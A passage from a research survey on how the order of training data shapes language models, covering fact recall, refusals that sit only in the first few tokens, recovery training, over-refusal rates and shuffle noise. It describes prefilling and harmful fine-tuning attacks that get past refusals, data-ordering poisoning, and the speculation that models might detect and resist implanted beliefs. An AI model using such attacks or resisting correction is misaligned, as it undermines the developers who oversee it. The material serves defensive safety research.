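With a single random order, the model still sees each person's facts in only one sequence, so it can still learn most of them as continuations of the preceding text. The random order also removes the one regularity that had helped, which was that the birth date followed every name. With the fixed order, the fine-tuned model answered 33% of the birth date questions correctly, which accounts for more than half of the 9.7% average. Permutation helps when the model sees the same person's facts in several orders.

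Repeating the name also helps. With five rewrites in the fixed order, the classifier could identify the employer from the name 5.5% of the time. When every sentence used the full name instead of a pronoun, it could do so 98.1% of the time. Ordinary training may have done fairly well on the biographies that Saito and colleagues used because those also repeated the full name in every sentence, and because they mixed questions into the training. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed in questions from the start, accuracy on single, fixed-order biographies was 86.6%.

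Partial shuffling leaves some of the problem in place, because any order that stays constant across versions can become a cue. In one dataset, the researchers grouped the six sentences into three pairs, such as university before major, and shuffled the pairs but kept the order within each one. The model predicted the major much more accurately once it had seen the university, even though the wording varied.

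### Newer models

These results came from small models trained from scratch. In *Diffusion-Inspired Masked Fine-Tuning for Knowledge Injection in Autoregressive LLMs*, Pan, Hahami and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of order on four Llama and Qwen models that had already been fully trained. They fine-tuned the models on 94 Wikipedia articles about events in 2025, plus ten rewrites of each article. One set of rewrites kept the information in its original order and the other rearranged it. They scored each answer by the share of words in the correct answer that appeared in the model's answer.

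With rewrites that kept the original order, the four models scored 62% to 71% on questions that followed the order of the text, and rearranging the information added only 2 to 5 points. Rearranging helped much more on questions that went against the order of the text, where the models show the reversal curse, raising scores from 33–42% to 55–64%.

For direct questions, new wording accounted for most of the improvement, and reordering mattered far less than in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments. Pan and colleagues found the same on 100 invented biographies, where five rewrites that kept the original order were enough to raise Llama 3.1 8B's score from 12.1% to 96.2%. A model that has already learned to answer questions about people may need less help linking a fact to a name, though the two studies also differ in size and scoring.

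Masked training can replace much of this rewriting. Llama 3.1 8B scored 98% on direct questions without any rewrites when the researchers trained it with masked copies, as Coda-Forno and colleagues did, but each training step took about twice as much computation. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) reports a related advantage: masked diffusion models can train on the same data for up to 100 passes and benefit almost as much as they would from fresh data, compared with about four passes for next-token models. The paper attributes this partly to the diffusion models' exposure to different token orders.

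*KItCAT* (Pulivarthi, Bhushan and colleagues, 2026) gives the most recent evidence on denoising. Replacing random input tokens raised Mistral 7B's average accuracy from 17.6% to 27.7% across two technical manuals, a set of invented companies and a set of little-known Wikipedia topics. Denoising also helped Qwen3-14B and Llama-2 7B, and altering 15% to 30% of the tokens worked best. On the company documents, hiding random tokens matched training on ten times as much rephrased text, with about 15% of the compute. Combining token hiding with rephrasing worked better than either alone. The study did not measure accuracy by position, so it is better evidence that denoising helps than of why it helps.

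Researchers studying synthetic facts now commonly vary the text that states them. *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (2026) describes biographies of 400 invented people, with each person's four statements presented in all 24 orders "to remove ordering cues". A later paper in Allen-Zhu and Li's series, *Physics of Language Models* (2025), chooses new sentences each time a person appears, so that models store the facts and not the templates.

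### Cutting documents into chunks

Training programs can also break up a document's order even when nobody shuffles its sentences. Models train on fixed-length sequences, so a program usually joins documents end to end, cuts the result into chunks and shuffles the chunks. If a document is longer than a chunk, the model may train on its ending without its beginning.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Packing and Shuffling Strategies for Enhanced Performance in Generative Language Models*, found that when documents were longer than the training sequence on average, perplexity was lowest with chunks of exactly the sequence length. The 2024 preprint, *Refining Packing and Shuffling Strategies for Enhanced Performance in Generative Language Models*, gives figures for a 124-million-weight GPT-2 model trained on Wikipedia text in 64-token sequences. Perplexity was 207 with 16-token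 chunks, because each sequence then contained four unrelated fragments. It was 118 with 64-token chunks and 121 with 256-token chunks. The researchers used one shuffling seed, so the difference between 118 and 121 could be chance.

They also tried giving each sequence text from only one document and filling any leftover space with blank tokens. This lowered perplexity further, to 103, but required more training steps.

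These sequences are very short by current standards, and the experiments measure prediction, which can be nearly perfect even when recall is poor. Splitting a document into chunks might even help a model recall facts that appear late in it, since less text would come before them. But it would separate a conclusion from its reasons whenever a split falls between them.

### A prediction for documents about an AI's values

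For documents that describe an AI's values, these experiments support a prediction about recall and are not evidence about conduct.

Suppose every article about Wren's mistake explains only at the end that Wren reported it because customers rely on the dose being right. A model trained only on these articles should be worse at answering "Why does Wren report its mistakes?" than one also trained on versions that give the reason near the start. Naming Wren in the sentence that gives the reason should help too. Moving the reason to the front of every article would probably just make something else hard to recall. Writing several coherent versions is safer than shuffling the sentences of one, because a sentence that begins "This is why" makes no sense without the one before it. If the results of Pan and colleagues carry over, varying the wording would help most with direct questions, and varying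 the order with questions such as "Which assistant reports its mistakes because customers rely on the dose?".

A model's behaviour may depend instead on whether it links the situation to the reason. A pharmacist who asks a model to hide a mistake won't mention Wren, so the model would have to recall the reason from the situation. Articles that always describe the situation before the reason train the model to make that prediction. The order that makes Wren's reason harder to recall by name might therefore not harm the model's behaviour, and might even improve it.

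## Where refusals sit in responses and documents

Refusals in safety training data nearly always come in the first few words of a response, and models trained on this data almost never refuse later than that. Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe*, call this refusal position bias. When they sent 800 adversarial requests to the chat version of Llama 3 8B, it refused 480 times, 478 of them within the first five tokens. The 70B version refused 443 times, 441 of them within the first five tokens.

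Several teams have tried to make models refuse later in a response too. A model that does so may have learned to recognise harm wherever it appears, or it may just have learned to refuse at a new set of positions.

### Protection that lasts a few tokens

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, measured how far safety training reaches into a response. They took 330 harmful requests, each with a harmful answer that another model had written. At every position in each answer, they compared the next-token probabilities of a chat model with those of the base model it came from. For a request x and an answer y, the difference at position k is:

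D(k) = KL( p_chat(· | x, y₁…yₖ₋₁) ‖ p_base(· | x, y₁…yₖ₋₁) )

KL divergence is the sum over all possible next tokens v of P(v) × log(P(v)/Q(v)), and it is zero when the two models agree. Suppose the chat model begins with a refusal word with probability 0.98 and the base model with probability 0.02. If we treat all refusal words as one outcome and everything else as another, the divergence is about 3.7.

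For both Llama 2 and Gemma, the divergence between the chat and base models was high at the first few tokens and much lower afterwards. Once a harmful answer had begun, each chat model continued it much as its base model would.

An extreme case shows why this is fragile. The probability of a whole harmful answer is the probability of its first token times the probability of the rest given that token. Training can make this product zero by reducing only the first factor to zero, even if the second stays at 1. The model then looks safe until something changes its first token. When the researchers forced Llama-2-7B-Chat to start with the first five tokens of a harmful answer, it went on to produce harmful content 42.1% of the time. The rate was 57.0% with 40 tokens and close to zero without forcing.

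In the reverse test, the Llama 2 base model, which had no safety training, gave harmful responses to 68.6% of the requests, but to 2.1% when the researchers made its responses start with "I apologize, but I cannot". Ordinary text rarely follows such an opening with the requested help, so the base model already tended to continue it with a refusal. A model could therefore do well on standard tests even if safety training had taught it only the opening.

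Fine-tuning experiments support this account. Training Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples raised its harmful response rate from 1.5% to 87.9% in six gradient steps, and its predictions changed most at the first few tokens. A repeat of the attack used a loss that strongly penalised changes to the first five tokens and only weakly penalised changes to later ones. The final harmful response rate was 4.6%, compared with 88.9% under ordinary fine-tuning.

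### Why training changes mainly the opening

The training loss covers every token of a refusal, but Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* that training changes only the opening because the later tokens produce small gradients. After "I cannot", the base model already predicts the rest of a refusal fairly well.

They prove a version of this for SFT and DPO. If the base model gives every later token a probability above 1 − ε, the gradient of its predictions at those positions is smaller than C√(2ε), where C is a constant. The later predictions then stay close to the base model's over a limited number of small steps. Later tokens in the Llama models they measured had average probabilities closer to 0.5 than to 1, so the theorem describes a tendency in real models rather than a strict limit. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens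 Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) also attributes the problem to gradients concentrated at early positions.

The content of the training data also contributes. Qi and colleagues point out that people don't naturally write responses that begin with harmful help and then refuse. Reinforcement learning rarely supplies such examples either, because a model that always opens with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening to penalise. As with reversed facts, the model gets no practice at a prediction it will later need, in this case a refusal after a harmful start.

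### Responses that begin badly and recover

As a remedy, Qi and colleagues propose writing those missing examples. Suppose a pharmacist asks Wren to keep its mistake out of the log. An ordinary training response starts with "I can't leave that out". A recovery example is deliberately incoherent. It might start with "I've deleted the entry and", then switch mid-sentence to "I can't leave that out".

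Let x be a harmful request, h a harmful answer and r a refusal. The loss, averaged over the examples, is:

−α log p(r | x, h₁…hₖ) − (1 − α) log p(y′ | x′)

The first term trains the model to refuse after the first k tokens of the harmful answer. Those tokens are only context, so the model isn't trained to write them. Half the time k is zero, which gives an ordinary refusal, and otherwise k is a random number from 1 to 100. The second term uses harmless requests x′ and the original model's responses y′ to preserve the trained model's usefulness. The experiments used an α of 0.2 and 256 safety examples.

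After this training, Llama-2-7B-Chat gave harmful responses 2.8% of the time when five tokens of its response were forced, and 4.5% when 40 were. Its divergence from the base model rose at later positions, as it has with an easy-to-hard curriculum. The success rate of one kind of adversarial prompt, which forces no part of the response, fell less, from 36.5% to 18.4%. The model's score on a general test of helpfulness hardly changed.

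The retrained model had also received more safety training data than the original, which could account for some of the improvement. Lyu and colleagues controlled for this by training three copies of Llama-2-7B-Chat on the same requests and refusals. One copy was trained on ordinary refusals, one on refusals after a harmful opening, and one on refusals after harmful text placed at varying points inside a refusal. They then tested each copy with harmful text both at the opening and inside a refusal. The table gives the attack success rates.

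| Training examples | 25 harmful tokens at the start | 25 harmful tokens later | 100 harmful tokens at the start | 100 harmful tokens later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | 75.3% | 76.6% | 84.3% | 85.8% |
| Recovery at the start | 3.8% | 18.4% | 20.9% | 34.3% |
| Recovery at varying points | 6.5% | 2.7% | 21.2% | 5.9% |

More ordinary safety data isn't enough. Practice at recovering from a bad opening carried over only partly to later positions, so the model had learned something general and something specific to the opening. The third copy practiced recovering at varying points, and this carried over almost completely to the opening. However, the variety of positions may not explain all of its advantage, because it also had harder examples. The training program tried 32 positions each time and kept the one where the model was most likely to continue the harmful text.

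In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) forced models to continue from harmful answers up to thousands of tokens long. After 500 tokens, a version of Gemma 2 9B trained on recovery examples refused 47% to 61% of the time across four sets of requests, while the original model almost never refused. The training had therefore helped well beyond the 100 tokens used in the recipe of Qi and colleagues. But refusals became steadily rarer as the harmful passage got longer. Harm should be easier to recognise in 500 tokens than in 25, so the decline suggests that the model learned to refuse within a range of positions rather than simply to judge the text. The model may also have still recognised the harm but become more likely to continue because the harmful passage was long.

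### Practising refusal at every position

A recovery example contains only one switch from harmful text to refusal. The method of Yuan and colleagues, called decoupled refusal training, adds a possible switch at every token. For a harmful request q, a refusal r and a harmful answer h, the loss is:

−log p(r | q, h₁…hₖ₋₁) − Σₜ log p("sorry" | q, h₁…hₜ₋₁)

The first term uses a recovery example in which the switch to a refusal can come anywhere in the harmful answer. The second trains the model to output "sorry" next at every position in the answer, so a 200-token answer trains the switch at 200 points instead of one. The researchers used 3,000 harmful requests and 60,000 ordinary instruction examples.

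They tested each part separately on Llama 3 70B. The first column of results comes from a test in which the harm becomes apparent only partway through the response. The second column averages that test with three others that also need no access to the model's weights. The last column covers two tests that require access to the weights.

| Training | Harm appears partway through | Average, no access to weights | Average, access to weights |
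|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | 86.0% | 63.6% | 84.5% |
| Recovery examples | 88.0% | 55.8% | 30.5% |
| "Sorry" at every position | 28.0% | 17.6% | 8.5% |
| Both | 21.5% | 11.8% | 3.0% |

Recovery examples alone had no effect in the first test. Using the harmful answers as the rejected responses in DPO didn't help there either, so exposure to harmful text was not enough. After training with the new methods, 50% to 55% of refusals came after the start of the response, compared with about 20% after ordinary training. With the "sorry" loss, 22.3% of responses contained a refusal after the thirtieth token.

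The model's false refusal rate rose from 18.8% to 64.0% on harmless requests that look harmful, such as a question about how to kill a Python program. Much of the new behaviour was evidently triggered by certain words rather than by actual harm in the request.

Adding 200 borderline examples to the training data lowered false refusals to 18.0%, while the average attack success rate rose from 8.8% to 13.2%. The model could therefore learn to tell harmless requests from harmful ones and keep most of its protection. But the 200 examples came from the same collection as the test questions, so the false refusal rate is probably higher than 18.0% on other harmless requests.

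### A safety signal at the start of the turn

In a chat, a few special tokens called the assistant header mark where the model's turn begins. In ordinary safety data, a refusal comes immediately after this header. Zhang and colleagues inserted a second header in the middle of a harmful response and found that models often stopped and refused.

To find out what information the header carries, they recorded the models' internal activations at headers inserted into harmful and harmless responses, then trained a linear classifier to tell the two apart. The classifier was right more than 99.5% of the time in every model family they tested. One trained on activations at the last ordinary token did considerably worse. In Llama 3.1 8B, harmful and harmless cases overlapped before the response began and became easier to separate as it went on, as one would expect if the model was gathering evidence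 from the text.

Inserting the header gives stronger evidence than a classifier trained on labelled examples, because it requires no training. The classifier shows only that the information is present. On Gemma 2 9B with 500 forced tokens, inserting the header raised the refusal rate from about zero to between 79% and 94%. Claude Sonnet 4 refused less than 25% of the time with 100 forced tokens, and inserting the header raised its refusal rate above 95%, even with 500 forced tokens.

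These models could recognise harm at any depth, but had learned to act on it mainly at the start of a turn. The header works by starting a new turn. Recovery-trained models, whose refusals fade, may also still recognise harm when they fail to refuse at 500 tokens, so researchers need to measure recognition and refusal separately.

*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) reports a similar separation inside a multilingual model. The signal that distinguishes harmful from harmless requests was clearest in the middle layers, while the change that produces a refusal grew towards the last layers. Their directions were almost unrelated, with a cosine of at most 0.10. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) reviews several studies that trace refusals to a small share of a model's components. These studies cover particular models and kinds of refusal, so they don't establish that safety is just a filter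 added at the end, as *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cautions.

A developer can also accept that the decision sits in one place and choose where. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes models that write an explicit decision before they reply. The researchers overwrote that decision to test its influence and concluded that it controls the reply.

### Safety verdicts in pretraining documents

Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Safe Data*, tried to build regular safety checks into a model from the start of pretraining. They split pretraining documents into segments of whole sentences, with each segment up to about 100 words long. After each segment, they inserted a small safety classifier's verdict, either "Safe" or "Unsafe" with a category such as violence. They followed each unsafe verdict with the token that ends a document, so that the model would learn to stop there. They added the same kind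 of verdicts to the SFT responses, and began each response with a verdict on the user's request.

Before any post-training, a 1.7-billion-weight model trained on 100 billion tokens of educational web text in this form gave harmful completions to 2.92% of test prompts, compared with 9.89% for a model trained on the plain text. The rate was 1.01% for a variant in which each verdict came with a hint of about 15 words describing what the next segment would cover.

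To find out which stage mattered, the team trained models with verdicts in pretraining, post-training, both or neither. They then forced each model to begin its response with 20 characters of a harmful answer.

| Where the verdicts appeared | Harmful responses after a forced opening |
|---|---|
| Neither stage | 64.24% |
| Pretraining only | 65.45% |
| Post-training only | 17.68% |
| Both stages | 7.47% |

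Most of the effect came from post-training. Verdicts in pretraining helped only if post-training continued them, and ordinary SFT removed their benefit completely. Because the verdicts appeared throughout pretraining, the experiment doesn't show when in pretraining safety data is most useful.

Visible verdicts show whether a model failed to check a text, in which case it wrote no verdict, or failed to recognise harm, in which case it wrote "Safe" after harmful text. The model trained with verdicts in both pretraining and post-training made fewer mistakes of both kinds than the model trained with them only in post-training. In a separate classification test, it caught 91.2% of unsafe responses, compared with 80.4% for the other model, although a slightly larger share of its alarms were false. Including verdicts in pretraining therefore improved the model's judgement as well as its habit of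 checking.

The habit remained fragile without two measures that Li and colleagues used in their main fine-tuning tests. They mixed a few of the original SFT examples into the new data and started each response with the token that opens a verdict. Removing both measures raised the harmful response rate from 0% to 20.75% after fine-tuning on harmless mathematics problems, and from 7% to 79.5% after fine-tuning on harmful examples. The opening token works much like the inserted header, because it puts the model back in a position where it has learned to judge.

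The effect of the regular spacing is less clear. In a smaller model, the rate after a forced opening was 21.2% with a verdict every 100 words, 27.0% with one every 200, 39.4% with one every 300 and 33.0% with one every 1,000. Closer spacing also means more verdicts, so these figures don't separate the effect of position from the effect of amount. A cleaner test would keep the number of verdicts fixed and scatter them irregularly. The verdicts also add a classifier's judgements to the text, so the method does more than rearrange existing content.

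Li and colleagues compare their model with SafeLM, an earlier model of the same size whose developers filtered and rewrote unsafe pretraining text. SafeLM's training text also contains safety tags, but at random places, so a tag can come before the passage it describes. Li and colleagues criticise SafeLM for refusing too much. It declined to write a travel itinerary in Shakespearean style and to help with an advertisement for nappies. On a set of ordinary requests, a grading model rated 88.7% of SafeLM's responses as helpful, compared with 96.0% for the model with regular verdicts. SafeLM also scored about half as well on following precise instructions, but it won more comparisons of overall response quality, 38% against 22.3%. Its training differed in many other ways, including six times as many pretraining tokens, so the comparison doesn't show that the placement of the tags caused the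 refusals.

The team's case against relying on filtering alone comes from a medical world with invented drugs and effects. The model could learn that a drug causes a harmful effect, but the researchers removed every statement that went from a harmful effect back to a drug that causes it. After a forced opening, the model still named such a drug 30.6% of the time. It probably learned to go backwards from other training text, which included reversed statements about safe effects and sentences that mentioned drugs and effects together in other forms, so the result may not be a true exception to the reversal curse. Regular verdicts reduced the rate to 7.6% without lowering accuracy on harmless questions.

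### Refusing first or explaining first

In the clearest test of order within a response, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, split safety responses into a one-sentence refusal statement, such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that", and a rationale that explains the problem with the request. They placed the statement at the beginning, middle or end and kept the rest of the response as close to the original as possible. They also made a version with only the rationale.

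They fine-tuned four base models on 256 safety examples in each form, mixed with 1,024 ordinary ones. The table shows how often each model helped with harmless requests that look harmful, such as "How do I blow up a balloon?".

| Base model | Refusal first | Refusal in the middle | Refusal last | Rationale alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40% | 55% | 56% | 65% |
| Mistral 7B | 52% | 57% | 60% | 76% |
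| Gemma 2 9B | 48% | 53% | 55% | 68% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 47% | 62% | 63% | 71% |

Moving the statement away from the beginning reduced false refusals in all four models. The difference between the middle and the end is too small to interpret. In all three positions, the models complied with no more than 4% of directly harmful requests, so moving the statement did little harm to safety. Removing it reduced false refusals further, but that changes the content as well as the order, and compliance with harmful requests reached 6% in some cases.

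When the refusal comes first, the model has to predict it from the request alone, and a phrase like "blow up" is an easy cue. Kim and Kim found some evidence for this in Llama. They removed words from harmless requests to see which words most affected the start of the response. For the model trained with the refusal first, the most influential words were usually risky-sounding or irrelevant. For the model trained on rationales alone, the most influential words related to the meaning of the request in more than 97% of cases.

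Some of the effect comes from repeated wording rather than from refusing. When every rationale began with "Thank you for asking!", Llama helped with 45% of the harmless requests, down from 65% with no fixed opening. Those words appeared only in the safety examples, so they may have become a signal that a refusal was coming. Using 15 different refusal statements instead of one raised the share of harmless requests it helped with from 40% to 55%, as did moving the statement to the middle.

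Models trained on just the first sentence of each rationale still helped with far more harmless requests than those trained on refusal statements of about the same length, so length doesn't explain the results. The content of the rationale mattered too. Llama helped with 75% of the harmless requests when the rationales named the action the user had asked about, and 63% when they referred only to "this kind of behavior".

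In another experiment, the researchers added the refusal statement only to training responses whose requests contained one chosen word, such as "shoot" or "steal". Llama then helped less often with harmless requests containing that word. For "shoot", the rate fell from 88% to 72%, but it stayed at 88% or above when the researchers chose other words. The evidence for "money" is weaker, because help with those requests fell from 60% to 42% when they chose any other word and to 36% when they chose "money" itself. Each figure comes from 50 questions, so the difference between 42% and 36% is only three answers.

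If these results carry over to Wren, training it on conversations that explain why customers rely on an accurate log before refusing to alter it should produce fewer needless refusals than training it on conversations that open with a stock apology. It may not make Wren better at stopping once it has begun a bad response. On adversarial requests, Llama complied about equally often whether it had trained on rationales alone (20%) or with the refusal first (21%). Those tests didn't include the versions with the refusal in the middle or at the end, which would give a model practice at refusing later in a response.

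## Random shuffling: how much two orders of the same examples differ

A developer who fine-tunes a model on Wren's five hundred conversations usually shuffles them randomly, and a different seed would give a different order. The difference between two runs with different shuffles is the baseline for judging the effect of any deliberate ordering. The two models usually have almost the same prediction loss, but how much their behavior differs depends partly on which behaviors the examples don't determine.

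### Why two training steps do not commute

Take two examples, a and b, with gradients g_a and g_b at the current weights θ. A plain gradient step on a moves the weights to θ − ηg_a. The step on b then uses b's gradient at this new point, which is roughly g_b − ηH_b g_a, because H_b describes how b's gradient changes as the weights move. The two orders therefore end at:

a then b: θ − ηg_a − ηg_b + η²H_b g_a

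b then a: θ − ηg_a − ηg_b + η²H_a g_b

Everything proportional to η cancels, which leaves a difference of η²(H_b g_a − H_a g_b).

Suppose a model has a single weight θ. The loss on example a is ½(θ − 1)², which is lowest at 1, and the loss on example b is ½(θ + 1)², which is lowest at −1. Starting from 0 with a learning rate of η = 0.5, a step on a moves the weight to 0.5. The gradient of the loss on b is 1.5 there, so a step on b then moves the weight down by 0.75, to −0.25. The reverse order ends at +0.25. In both cases the weight ends closer to the minimum of the last example, even though the average of the two losses is lowest at 0.

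A learning rate of 0.5 exaggerates the effect. At 0.01, the two orders end only 0.0002 apart. But at that rate, ten steps on a and then ten on b give a result about 0.018 from that of the reverse order, roughly 90 times as far. *Commute Your Domains* (2025) proves more generally that, for short stretches of training, the difference grows with the product of the time spent on each kind of data. The order of long blocks of similar text therefore matters much more than the order of two single examples.

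Suppose instead that each example's loss depends on a separate weight, with losses ½(θ₁ − 1)² and ½(θ₂ + 1)². A step on one example no longer changes the other's gradient, so H_b g_a and H_a g_b are both zero. With η = 0.5, both orders end at θ₁ = 0.5 and θ₂ = −0.5.

The formula has some predictive value in real models. *The Geometry of Sequential Learning* (2026) uses it to predict which order of two text domains transfers better. On Llama 3.2 1B, a simpler score based on whether the gradients point the same way was right 77.5% of the time. The score based on the formula was 16.2 percentage points more accurate.

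### An optimizer that remembers past gradients

A plain gradient step uses each gradient once and discards it, whereas AdamW's running averages carry it into later steps. That is why the effect of order can grow with η rather than η² in *Optimizer Memory Makes Shuffle Order a First-Order Source of Fine-Tuning Noise*. The simplest case is momentum, which updates an average m and then the weights:

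m ← βm + (1 − β)g, then θ ← θ − ηm

Over K steps, the gradient from step r receives a total weight of 1 − β^(K−r+1). Earlier gradients receive more weight because they stay in the average for more steps. With β = 0.9 and two steps, the earlier gradient has a weight of 0.19 and the later one 0.10. Swapping a and b then changes the result by 0.09η(g_b − g_a), even if neither gradient changes between steps. In the one-weight example with η = 0.01, the two orders end about 0.0018 apart, nine times as far as without momentum. The direction of the difference also reverses, because the later example has not yet had its full effect and the earlier one therefore has more influence.

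That delay makes the result less informative about a long run, because the later gradient gets the rest of its weight as training continues. By the same formula, every gradient except those from about the last forty steps ends up with a weight above 0.99. With plain momentum and a constant learning rate, this effect would therefore come mostly from the end of the run. This reasoning leaves out that AdamW rescales its steps using a slower average of squared gradients. The paper limits its result to a short window of training and notes that independent reshuffling can average out the effect across windows.

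Within such a window, the experiments match the theory closely. On Pythia-1B, the effect of swapping two blocks grew as the learning rate to the power of 1.99 without momentum and 1.00 with it. Shortening the optimizer's memory in step with the learning rate returned the exponent to 1.96. *Process-Tensor Tomography of SGD* (2026) reports that in image models, clearing the optimizer's stored averages removed the order sensitivity they had added.

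The optimizer study tested how shuffling affects the choice between two fine-tuning mixtures for Llama 3.2 1B, one with equal parts mathematics and code and one with a 70/30 split. It used 25 shuffles of each mixture and trained for 512 steps per run.

| Learning rate | Average difference in loss between mixtures | Standard deviation across shuffles | Single comparisons that reverse the average result |
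|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00005 | 0.00159 | 0.00111 | 16.5% |
| 0.0001 | 0.00083 | 0.00168 | 33.0% |
| 0.0002 | −0.00127 | 0.00422 | 43.7% |

The spread across shuffles grew almost in proportion to the learning rate, increasing 3.8-fold as the rate increased fourfold. All of these differences are too small for a user to notice, but they can mislead a researcher who trains each mixture once. The paper's formula gives about 15.7(σ/Δ)² runs per condition for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference Δ, where σ is the standard deviation across shuffles. That is 8 runs per mixture at the lowest learning rate and more than 170 at the highest.

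### Repeating one order hundreds of times

With random shuffling, the effects of order point in different directions from step to step and largely cancel. If every pass uses the same order, the effects can add up. After 500 passes, effects that always point the same way grow 500-fold, while random ones grow about 22-fold (the square root of 500).

*The Order Is The Message* (LeDoux, 2026) tested this on modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock, in this case after 9,973 values. The training set covered 0.3% of the possible inputs. With a fresh shuffle on every pass, the model reached 0.30% accuracy on new problems after 5,000 passes. Models trained on two fixed orders of the same examples reached 99.5%, one by pass 487 and the other by pass 659. A fourth order, designed to work against learning, prevented it entirely. The successful models represented numbers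 as waves, and the main frequency matched the structure of the ordering.

LeDoux concludes that order is a channel of information separate from the content of the examples. The wave frequencies support this, since no single example contains them. But one of the successful orders was a random shuffle that LeDoux reused on every pass, so much of the benefit seems to come from repeating the same order. LeDoux calculates that order accounts for about 85% of the cumulative gradient in each pass. That share was about the same in the runs that learned nothing, so it can't measure what a model learns from order.

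LeDoux worries that someone could influence a model through the order of its training examples without leaving any evidence in the examples themselves. If such an attack is possible, an auditor who reads every example but never checks the order would miss it. LeDoux also cites earlier work in which researchers degraded or manipulated models purely by reordering their data.

The experiment doesn't show that someone could give a language model a chosen value by ordering its training examples. It needed hundreds of passes in the same order on a narrow task, whereas pretraining usually makes about one pass and fine-tuning a few. An attacker would also have to know which order favours dishonesty, and no theory links orders to values as LeDoux's links them to wave frequencies. The defence is simple, since reshuffling the examples on every pass removed the effect in this experiment.

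### A trace of when the model learned something

Order can also change a model internally without any repeated sequence. In *Fresh in Memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on questions and answers about 16,000 famous people. They replaced the names with random strings so that the model couldn't draw on what it already knew. They split the people into six groups and trained on one group after another, making five passes over each.

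The researchers then asked the model a new kind of question about each person and recorded its activations. The average activations for the six groups lay along a line, in the order the model had been trained on them. A linear classifier could tell people in the first group from people in the last about 90% of the time, even for people it hadn't been trained on. It was less accurate on neighbouring groups.

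A group's position on this line mainly reflects when the model last trained on it. When the researchers trained again on an early group, it moved to the recent end. A group that received 15 passes instead of 5 also moved in that direction, so the signal also reflects the amount of training. Thirty more passes over all the groups shuffled together reduced the classifier's accuracy to about 63% but didn't erase the signal. Differences in the size of the activations or in the model's confidence explained little of it. Leftover momentum can't explain it, because the team reset the optimizer between groups.

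When the groups were mixed from the start, the classifier did no better than chance. The training stage was also harder to detect for individual examples than for people. When every person appeared in both stages but with different questions in each, a classifier could tell which stage had contained a particular question only about 60% of the time, and after mixed training it could not tell at all.

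A model can learn to report this information. After extra fine-tuning, a model trained in two stages correctly named the stage in which it had learned about a person for 79.8% of the people left out of that fine-tuning. Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggest that a model might use such a signal to recognise recently implanted beliefs and resist them, but they haven't shown that any model does this without being trained to use the signal. If the signal also appears for values, training on articles and conversations about Wren in one late block could produce a signal that spreading the same texts throughout training would not.

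### Conflicting answers and separate inputs

AI safety researchers have argued in online discussions that order should matter mainly when examples conflict. If examples teach different answers to the same request, the model can't fit them all, so the later ones may determine its answer. Fine-tuning that removes a chat model's refusals creates this kind of conflict between training stages. Examples about separate inputs don't conflict, so their order should matter much less. As evidence, the researchers cite large models that can reproduce passages from early in pretraining. In one model with 12 billion parameters, the passages it could reproduce were spread evenly across the training run.

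The one-weight and two-weight examples fit this argument, but the mathematics depends on whether training examples share weights. Language models use many of the same weights for every input, so separate inputs can still interfere with each other.

The evidence from memorization is also weaker than it looks. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) placed single copies of documents at different points in the training of OLMo 2, an open model. Measurements during training showed that later data overwrote most of each document's trace, yet at the end early documents were about as detectable as late ones. Less later data had overwritten the late documents, but the model was trained on them at a lower learning rate, and the final measurement could not separate these two differences. *Hubble* (2025) did find an effect of order at the end of training. Models trained on certain passages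 only early in pretraining remembered them less well than models trained on them only late.

A bigger problem for the argument is that examples can agree with each other and still fit more than one rule. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of parentheses. Every accepted string had equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses and was properly nested. Every rejected string failed both conditions, so a model could learn either rule. The test strings had equal numbers of each parenthesis but incorrect nesting, which showed which rule each model had learned.

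All the models classified at least 99% of familiar strings correctly. On the test strings, changing only the order of the training examples often changed accuracy by 10 points or more. Changing only the initial weights had an effect of similar size, and the largest difference from either source exceeded 90 points.

These demonstrations are ambiguous, like Wren's five hundred conversations, which either honesty or fear of lawsuits could explain. Training on them in two different orders might therefore produce assistants that behave identically in similar conversations but differ when honesty and fear of lawsuits conflict. No published experiment appears to have tested this.

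The parentheses models had at most about 150,000 weights and no pretraining. Pretraining might normally favour one motive over the other, but results can still vary between runs that start from a pretrained model. In *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations* (2023), the fine-tuning runs started from identical pretrained image models and differed only in how the training program batched the data. In two settings, most of the five runs learned a general rule for whether two shapes were the same, while one or two did much worse on new kinds of images.

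### Safety after a reshuffle

*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a safety test that varies only the shuffle. The researchers took 75 base models with 1 billion weights each, three trained on each of 25 pretraining datasets. They gave each base model the same SFT and DPO twice, changing only the order of the examples. They collected 20 responses to each of 3,212 adversarial requests from each of the 150 resulting models, and compared each pair of models on how often they failed to refuse each request.

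| What differed between the two models | Correlation across requests |
|---|---|
| Post-training order only | 0.984 |
| Pretraining run as well | 0.811 |
| Pretraining run and dataset as well | 0.779 |

Reshuffling the post-training data had almost no effect on which requests got past the model's refusals. It had more effect on how often requests got past them overall, accounting for 19% of the variance in the average rate (uncertainty range 11% to 37%). Given the paper's figures for the total spread, this implies a standard deviation of roughly 2 percentage points between shuffles. Some of this variation may come from the hardware, since parallel processors round numbers slightly differently from run to run.

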